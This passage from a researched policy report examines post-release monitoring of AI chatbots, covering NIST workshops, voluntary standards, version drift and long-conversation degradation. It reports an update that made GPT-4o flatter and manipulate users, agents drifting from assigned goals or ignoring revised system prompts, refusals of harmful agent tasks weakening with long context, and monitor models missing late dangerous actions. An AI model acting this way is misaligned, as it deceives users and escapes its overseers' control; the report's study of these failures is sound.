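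Much of the evidence for this view is in AI 800-4, the March 2026 report on monitoring written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao and colleagues list many difficulties that people have had in monitoring AI systems, but they do not argue for or against mandates.

### What practitioners told NIST

In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops. One included 33 staff from federal agencies, and another included 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society. The third, for the NIST AI Consortium, drew 157 people, including academics, outside evaluators and companies that deploy AI. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team also reviewed 87 papers.

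This is a good way to find problems, but it can't show how common they are. The participants already had an interest in monitoring, and a single participant's comment could put a problem on the list. The review also covered only papers released by June 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed since.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks that a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks that the service runs steadily. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, including whether its outputs are good and whether people can see how it works. Security monitoring looks for weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Compliance monitoring checks whether the system meets laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring examines its wider effects on human flourishing.

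A law that required "monitoring" without specifying which kind could therefore lead companies to do a lot of work in the wrong category. A company could keep excellent records of server failures and attempted break-ins while knowing nothing about how its chatbot replies after 200 turns. A decline in the safety of those replies would mainly fall under functionality monitoring, where participants described very basic gaps.

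### Why guidance might have to come first

Participants asked whether companies had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", the sizes of change that should trigger a review or a correction. Lawmakers could simply choose a threshold, but results from small tests vary by chance. Suppose a law required 95% of replies to people in crisis to be safe, and an inspector scored 100 replies from a chatbot whose true rate was 96%. The chatbot would fail about one time in five. One participant complained that people who monitor AI ignore this kind of uncertainty.

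A threshold is also of little use unless someone can tell which replies were safe. Participants said they lacked good ground truth, meaning a trusted set of correct answers. In live use, correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to a paper by Dolin and colleagues that Rao and colleagues cite. Two clinicians may disagree about whether a reply to a suicidal user was safe, and lawmakers would have to decide whose judgement counted.

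Drift is hard to detect partly because both a chatbot and its users change. As with incident reports, a higher count of unsafe replies may only mean that more people are using the chatbot. Participants wanted to know how to tell when a model has become outdated, and how to monitor drift when a company keeps adjusting the system in response to its own monitoring.

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman list open questions that include how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, how to measure complex interactions of many turns, and when evaluators can rely on an AI judge. A company that tested its chatbot on simulated users for 200 turns would need answers to all three. NIST's *Outline* of a general standard for testing AI puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and because some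 suffer from a "lack of maturity".

The diversity of uses would be a problem even with mature methods. A chatbot for nurses should be able to discuss lethal doses in detail, and one for 13-year-olds usually shouldn't, so the same reply could be right in one product and dangerous in the other. Workshop participants said that such differences prevented them from building shared monitoring tools. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, offers a four-stage method that each organisation can use to develop its own assessment, instead of one test for everybody.

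Companies can also game fixed metrics. Participants mentioned Goodhart's Law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If regulators judged chatbots by how often they mentioned a crisis line, a company could get a perfect score by adding the number to every reply, and users would soon stop noticing it. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. Short conversations are much cheaper to test than long ones, so a company under a general duty to test might run thousands of short tests and never check how the model behaves at turn 200.

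NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have been trained on, initially with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden tests reduce gaming because developers cannot train a model on the answers, but they do not correct a badly chosen metric.

Participants also reported significant costs, especially for lengthy agent tasks and for monitoring that needs human reviewers, and difficulty hiring qualified staff. It is reasonable to infer that small firms would suffer most, because much of the cost of designing a test doesn't depend on the number of customers, although Rao and colleagues did not compare large firms with small ones. If a testing programme cost $300,000 a year, it would equal 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $3 million, and 0.01% of the revenue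 of a company that earned $3 billion.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California did by postponing audits of smaller chatbot companies until 2032. But a small company may offer the riskier product. A counselling app with 5,000 users could have more long conversations about suicide than a general assistant with many times that number.

A premature mandate could also slow the research it depends on. One workshop participant said compliance had become so burdensome that months could pass before an organisation approved a study on human subjects, even one exempt from the usual rules. Rules may also become outdated quickly. Manheim and colleagues, in a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, think standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

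### What the same participants asked for

Many people at the workshops wanted more guidance, and participants generally did not ask governments to leave them alone. One complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Another said one barrier was the "lack of requirements (or more generally incentives)" for companies to worry about harm to people. A third said that if customers don't want to pay for monitoring, nobody has a reason to build it.

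These comments weaken the case for waiting, since they suggest that the methods are immature partly because so few companies have to use them. The comments are few and anonymous, and participants who wanted a standard may have wanted a voluntary one rather than legislation. Still, the comments make it hard to cite the report as expert support for waiting.

Lawyers who advise companies have noticed the same gap, but they do not necessarily conclude that the duties are a mistake. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a commentary on the AI Act, calls for a realistic assessment of what companies can monitor now. It recommends closing the gap with more work on technical standards and clearer guidance from regulators.

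### What the voluntary standards contain

If guidance is to come before obligation, the quality of the guidance matters a great deal. The best-known US guidance is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and regularly while in operation. It also recommends that they monitor a system's functionality and behaviour in production, carry out a plan for monitoring after deployment, and use data from the field to identify measurable improvements or declines. A companion guide, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2.4*, suggests comparing measurements from live use with the same measurements from before release.

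An organisation that did all this conscientiously would have a good chance of noticing drift between versions. But NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) doesn't fix a context length, a number of turns or an interval for retesting, and organisations decide how often to review their risks. NIST is revising the framework. The only instruction it mentions for the revision is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect monitoring.

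NIST's more detailed work on testing is at an earlier stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models and agents. Such guidance would make a single test more trustworthy, but a company would still have to decide when to repeat it on a released product. The announcement does not mention conversation length. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one of the settings in the draft is the number of times to run each test item, which evaluators choose mainly by weighing cost against uncertainty.

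A newer international guide, the July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), also omits tests of long tasks, because it excludes tests of agents. NAAIMES, a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, noted that many of the document's practices apply to agents anyway and referred readers to other guides, including AI 800-2.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared it with the AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems. BSI found that the standard's only match for post-market monitoring was a requirement to evaluate the organisation's performance, and that it had no match for reporting serious incidents. NIST has matched its own advice on deciding how often to review risks with the standard's clauses on risk and impact assessment. A company that follows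 the standard therefore also chooses its own interval between risk reviews.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies older software testing standards to AI, and testers choose their methods according to the risks (ISO, 2025). In January 2026, SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) listed two relevant parts as still under development. Part 7 covers red teaming, a form of adversarial testing, and Part 8 covers systems that answer written prompts with text.

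Part 8 is the closest of these documents to a standard for chatbots. It will cover the assessment of quality, including safety, and a working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed it (Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems* (2026)). The published summary mentions methods, analysis and documentation, but no context length or number of turns. The drafters could still add these, since the text isn't final.

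If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced EN 18286, the first standard written to support the AI Act, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

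EN 18286 covers post-market monitoring, changes to AI systems and the reporting of serious incidents, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). But it is a quality management standard, so it mainly helps a company set up procedures. An auditor could use it to check that a company has a monitoring process and follows it, and still not know whether the process includes long conversations.

A test of that kind would fit more naturally in a standard on robustness. The European Commission has requested separate specifications for accuracy and for robustness. However, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list of the major standards in progress in July, includes a European title on evaluating computer vision but none devoted to robustness. The equivalent for language on that list, ISO/IEC 23282, is an international standard and was also unfinished. A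 European standard on managing AI risks was at the consultation stage in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Document | Status | Monitoring after release | Context length, turns or retest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, published 2023, under revision | Recommends monitoring behaviour in production | None; the organisation decides how often to review risks |
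| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed March 2026 | Covers how to run a test, not when to repeat it | None in NIST's announcement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, published 2023 | Organisation evaluates its own performance | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Voluntary, published November 2025 | Testers choose tests according to risk | None in ISO's summary |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Draft | Will cover quality and safety of text systems | None in ISO's summary |
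| EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited by the Commission in October | Procedures for monitoring, changes and incidents | None in BSI's summary |
| prEN 18228 on risk management | Draft, consultation in May 2026 | Will cover the management of risks | Not settled |

### What the developers have promised

Companies can promise more than these documents recommend. The broadest commitment that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (the owner of Google DeepMind) and Microsoft have all signed is the EU's Code of Practice. They promise to monitor their most capable models for as long as they offer them, but not to test any particular conversation length, and the code may not cover harm to people in crisis.

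The main change in 2026 was to enforcement. The Commission can now fine providers for breaching the duties behind the Code, and California can penalise large developers that depart from their own published frameworks. These powers make it harder for companies to drop a commitment quietly, but they don't add any commitment on long conversations.

Some companies already do more than the rules require. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results on multi-turn conversations about suicide, which shows that such tests are feasible for the largest developers. But a company that publishes a result once has not promised to repeat the test after the next update, or to publish the result if it is worse.

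### The test case under voluntary standards

Under NIST's framework, the company behind the hypothetical chatbot should monitor its behaviour in production, but if the company only repeats the short tests from March, it will keep getting 99%. The strongest reason the framework gives for going further is its recommendation that organisations measure performance in conditions similar to actual use. If many users reach turn 200, the tests should too. The company should also document any risk it chooses not to measure or cannot measure. If it did, it would at least have a written record that it had never tested long conversations.

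Under the framework, the company should tell the people affected about the fall to 90% and respond to the risk. But it sets its own risk tolerance, and nobody can penalise it for ignoring the framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, which a customer could easily mistake for evidence about the model's replies. EN 18286 is for providers with duties under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so a company with a general chatbot has no legal reason to use it.

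### Whether the methods will mature without a duty

The main objection to waiting is that people rarely get good at measuring something that nobody has to measure. European standards provide some evidence for this. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 because the AI Act created a need for it, and in October 2025 they sped up their work to meet what they called an urgent demand. Without the law, there would probably be no European standard on post-market monitoring of AI.

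The accelerated procedure saves time by reducing review. A draft that national members approve at the consultation stage can be published without the usual final vote, and comments wait for the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). CEN and CENELEC described this as an exceptional and temporary measure. The standards were still late, and EU lawmakers cited this as a reason for delaying the high-risk rules. A legal deadline can get standards written sooner, but it cannot ensure that they are good or on time.

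Measurement methods are also improving without a mandate. NIST tested a statistical technique on results from 22 frontier models and found that in many cases it estimates the uncertainty in their scores more precisely than current methods do. Researchers at Princeton University measured the reliability of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Repeated runs show whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always fails the same tasks, which its developer can then work on, or fails unpredictably on any of them. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers told NIST that the tools for such tests "exist today".

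One of the benchmarks in the same study, which simulates customer service, had errors in its answer key. When the researchers restricted the analysis to tasks they had verified, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. A regulator that had made the original benchmark compulsory would have marked companies down because of errors in the test.

But voluntary research of this kind depends on what data outsiders can access. The Princeton team could run public benchmarks as often as it liked, but only the company can compare its chatbot's real conversations in March with those in June. Workshop participants gave plausible reasons why companies might not do this without being required to, including cost and indifferent customers. A mandate would give companies a reason to pay for monitoring, and would probably make it cheaper because more firms would find it worthwhile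 to develop the tools.

Most objections to a mandate are objections to a compulsory pass mark. A law could instead require companies to test released products, publish their methods, results and margins of error, and state what they did not test. A company could choose test items that suit its product, and a noisy result would not automatically put it in breach. Companies would still game the tests to some extent, because they don't like publishing bad results. They might also choose easy tests, which is already the weakness of the EU's Code. The law would therefore need at least a few fixed requirements, such as which conversation lengths to compare.

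Postponing legislation doesn't necessarily keep guidance voluntary, either. The Box Commons, a small organisation, told NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance, professional credentials and insurance. An insurer that asked for tests under AI 800-2 could make them a condition of doing business without new legislation.

The argument for waiting would be stronger with a stated end point, such as the publication of ISO/IEC 42119-8 or a successful trial of long-conversation tests by several laboratories. Without one, it would justify waiting indefinitely if standards go out of date within a year, because the methods would never be settled enough.

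## Evidence on whether released models change between versions

How much governments would lose by waiting depends partly on how often released models change. If a model behaved the same way for years, a good test before release would stay accurate and later monitoring would find little. But many models change while keeping the same name, and their providers don't always announce the change or even notice it.

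### The prime-number study

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models were told to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it said 98.7% of the numbers were not prime.

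The first version of the study used only the 500 primes, so the correct answer was always yes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). On 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost ability. A model acquires its abilities during pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which costs less and affects which of those abilities it displays.

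Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, which produced the figures above. These were very different from Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, and this may explain how the March version reached 84% despite the claim that it was only guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised easy composites, such as even numbers, and guessed "prime" for the rest. If so, the June version had lost something useful, though perhaps only the tendency to work through the question. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored only 59.6%.

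The distinction between behaviour and capability affects what a regulator should count as a change. A rule that required a new assessment only when a model's capabilities changed might not have applied in June 2023, even though software that relied on the March behaviour could have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that users may suffer about equally whether a model's behaviour or its capabilities change. The EU's Code of Practice avoids the gap in such a rule by covering propensities as well as capabilities.

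The distinction also affects the remedy, since a new prompt may restore a behaviour but can't give the model an ability it lacks. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a model that stops answering questions about weapons after an update may still be able to answer them, and somebody may find a prompt that makes it do so.

The original choice of numbers also shows why developers need to test both kinds of case, as Anthropic does when it measures both harmless replies and refusals of harmless requests.

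### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The study compared two labelled versions, so it did not show that anyone had changed a model secretly. Users of the ChatGPT app have less control over which version they get. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. The update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

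The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and it later described this as "the wrong call".

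User ratings were a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a model that had learned to please people would score well on them. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's A/B tests also included the same kind of rating among their metrics.

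Monitoring after release worked much better. OpenAI staff followed early usage and feedback for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, to test for sycophancy, and to let behavioural problems block a release.

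### Serving faults in Claude

A model can also get worse when nobody has tried to change its behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

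About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The share of all requests that went to a wrong server was much lower, because each person sends many messages. After one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people were affected much more than the averages suggest.

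The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The third fault involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next token.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy to detect a small drop in quality, and even if every misrouted request in early August had produced a wrong answer, the average score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late that month. Its privacy controls then limited which conversations engineers could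 read, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The company said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 also involves Claude Code, but this time the product changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

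| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After an hour's idleness in a session, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn | The agent became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A new system prompt limited most final answers to 100 words and text between tool uses to 25 | Coding got worse, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

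Anthropic had made the first change deliberately and told users about it. The second, a bug, passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. A test that ran without an hour's pause would not have triggered it. The bug would have looked to users like drift within a conversation, although an update had caused it.

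The third change showed no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

None of the three changes affected the API, so a company with its own programming agent built on the same models would have had no problem, and an outside auditor testing the API would have found nothing wrong.

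These three accounts come from the companies themselves and would leave out any fault that nobody noticed or that a company preferred not to explain, so they are weak evidence of how often such faults occur. They do show that careful developers can run many tests before a change and still miss its effects. Most of the faults concerned quality more than safety, but the regression in Claude's handling of suicide and self-harm that Anthropic reported in June 2026 shows that safety can also get worse from one version to the next.

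### Testing whether an interface serves the model it names

Outsiders can check some models without relying on companies' own accounts. Many firms sell access to models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama, so an auditor can compare the replies from a firm's interface with those from the original weights. A firm might quantise a model (store its weights less precisely) to save money, which can change its replies.

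*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source, to check whether an interface serves the original model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and to the interface and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. Replies vary even if the models are identical, because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random. The auditor therefore compares replies in pairs and counts the positions at which they match.

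Suppose two replies from the original model match at 20 positions on average, two from the interface match at 24, and one from each match at 16. The distance between the two sources, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is 20 + 24 − (2 × 16) = 12, before scaling. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two new groups and recalculate the distance. If the shuffled groups almost never produce a distance that large, the sources probably differ.

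In trials with models that the researchers had altered themselves, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It could even detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one company's interface to one model, in the summer of 2024. They accepted either of two common levels of precision as faithful to Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 endpoints still differed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and reports that no provider learned of the results before publication.)

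A difference does not necessarily mean that the replies are worse, as the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on coding problems. The test can also miss real changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms it allows. Conversely, copies of the same model could look quite different when companies ran them on different software.

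### Audits that run continuously

A single audit can't show when an endpoint changed, and repeating this audit every hour for a year would cost about $146 per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces the cost to 14 cents. It uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some interfaces return along with the reply. The researchers sent the single letter "x", requested one token, and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted. This test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

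Researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although they would have found about six at the average rate. This suggests that a provider can keep a version stable if it tries. The researchers asked some of the companies about the suspected changes, but none confirmed or explained any.

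Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned these probabilities. A later method, described by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the two stops appearing.

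The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight showed persistent changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Most of the endpoints were inexpensive, so the result provides little evidence about the leading companies' best models. The method also requires a new search for suitable prompts for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids that step by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

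### Connecting the safety results to the model in use

A regulator who reads a safety report also needs to know whether it describes the model that people are using now. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose. Seven of them publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which of the dated versions in the API it covers. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

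One researcher did the scoring and another checked the evidence. The findings cover only public information, and the companies may well have better internal records. The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical, since Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can check that the version has not changed.

Contracts are another obstacle, since six of the nine developers either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking and three triggers for disclosure. A change to a component such as the system prompt or a classifier would have to be logged within a fixed time. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a large shift in capabilities or refusals would require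 a full new evaluation. The first trigger would have covered the 2026 change to Claude Code's system prompt, but not the serving faults of 2025, because the provider didn't know at the time that it had made a change to log.

### What only the provider can establish

Outsiders can now detect very cheaply that an interface has changed, provided the change affects most requests. The cheapest tests can't identify the cause, and a harmless change of hardware may produce the same result as a weakened safeguard. After detecting a change, an outsider can run a safety test if the terms of service allow it.

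Faults that affect few requests are much harder to find from outside. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a daily check of a few prompts will nearly always miss them. Changes in an app may not appear in the API. Outsiders can test the app itself, but because of A/B tests, two testers may unknowingly be using different versions. Only the provider can say which version answered a particular user, on which server and with which system prompt.

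In the test case, an outsider who had tracked the model through the API might be able to show that something changed in April. To show that the change made replies at turn 200 less safe, someone would have to run the same long conversations on the March and June versions. An outsider can do this only if the company still offers the March version, and even then can test only the model, without the chatbot's old system prompt and classifiers. The company can test the whole March product if it kept a copy.

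## Evidence on whether behaviour worsens in long conversations and tasks

A chatbot's replies may get worse as a conversation goes on, even if the company never changes the chatbot. Researchers have measured three such effects. A model may get more answers wrong, stop following instructions it received at the start, or become less careful about dangerous subjects. These effects don't always occur together. For instance, a model that can no longer complete complicated tasks will fail at harmful ones as well as useful ones.

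### Lost accuracy

The best-known study of accuracy, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), compares conversations that contain the same information. The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, arithmetic and writing, and split each one into pieces. One instruction asks when Jay will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time.

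"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports tests of 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93% of the time from whole instructions and 46% of the time from pieces. When models received all the pieces together in one message, they kept about 95% of their score on whole instructions, so the rewording of the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

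Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had lost ability or consistency. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which is roughly its best performance, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem, but their results varied much more from run to run. A tester who ran each conversation only once could therefore get a good result from a very unreliable model.

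However, this is not mainly an effect of length. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the instruction was split across just two messages, and splitting it further, into as many as eight, made little difference. The study shows that models handle gradually revealed information badly, but not how they behave at turn 200.

Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in September, and all of them scored lower when the information came in pieces. The drop depended heavily on the model and the task, and was smallest for summaries. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same drop on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Letting the model search for documents improved its answers but did not remove the drop, which was largest with the best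 search method.

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models 542 programming tasks in which the requirements changed over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier in the conversation, and later turns rarely restored it.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on first questions to 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost more points but still scored higher. This is weaker evidence of drift than the earlier comparisons, because follow-up questions may be harder than first questions.

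Some studies find an effect of length itself, but not in every model. In *FronTalk* (2026), conversations about building websites could exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well, but Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 performed much worse in later turns. Length can also affect a model that is checking another model's work. According to Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Anthropic's researchers found in May 2026 that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came late in a long interaction.

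### Forgotten instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether chatbots keep following the system prompt as a conversation gets longer and the prompt gets further from the latest message. They had two copies of a model talk to each other with different system prompts. One prompt, for example, might tell the model to always reply in French. They then went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a fixed question, and used a short program to check whether the answer was in French.

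In 200 conversations of eight rounds each, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less closely as the conversation went on. It even began to follow the other speaker's system prompt, which it could only have inferred from that speaker's messages. One strength of the test is that a program can score it without a judge model. But the models tested date from 2023, and the instructions concerned language or format rather than safety.

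Later work is more encouraging. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in several multi-turn tasks and that reminding the model of its goal reduced it.

Agents have improved too. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo et al. (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from colleagues pressed them to reduce emissions. The researchers measured drift as 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T, where S is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that work against it, and T is the total budget. An agent that invests everything as instructed scores 0, one that splits the money equally scores 0.5, and one that invests everything against its instructions scores 1.

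GPT-4o-mini drifted during the 30 steps of the simulation, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed virtually no drift. This is probably the clearest case of an effect shrinking from one generation of models to the next.

But the newer models did less well when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason first, typically recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all the handover experiments. Menon and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and saw large differences between runs, so the ranking of the other models is uncertain.

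Such handovers also happen in ordinary use, for example when OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. A company could test the new model thoroughly in fresh conversations and still not see how it behaves in conversations that another model started.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the system prompt halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. If a company rewrites its system prompt to correct a fault, the correction may therefore work in new conversations but not in some that are already under way.

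### Weakened safe behaviour

A model may refuse harmful tasks more or less often as its context grows. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful agent tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler text. With random filler, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks at first and about 40% at the longest setting. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% at first. At 200,000 tokens, it refused about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half as many as at first according to its results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused at a fairly stable rate until it approached its maximum context.

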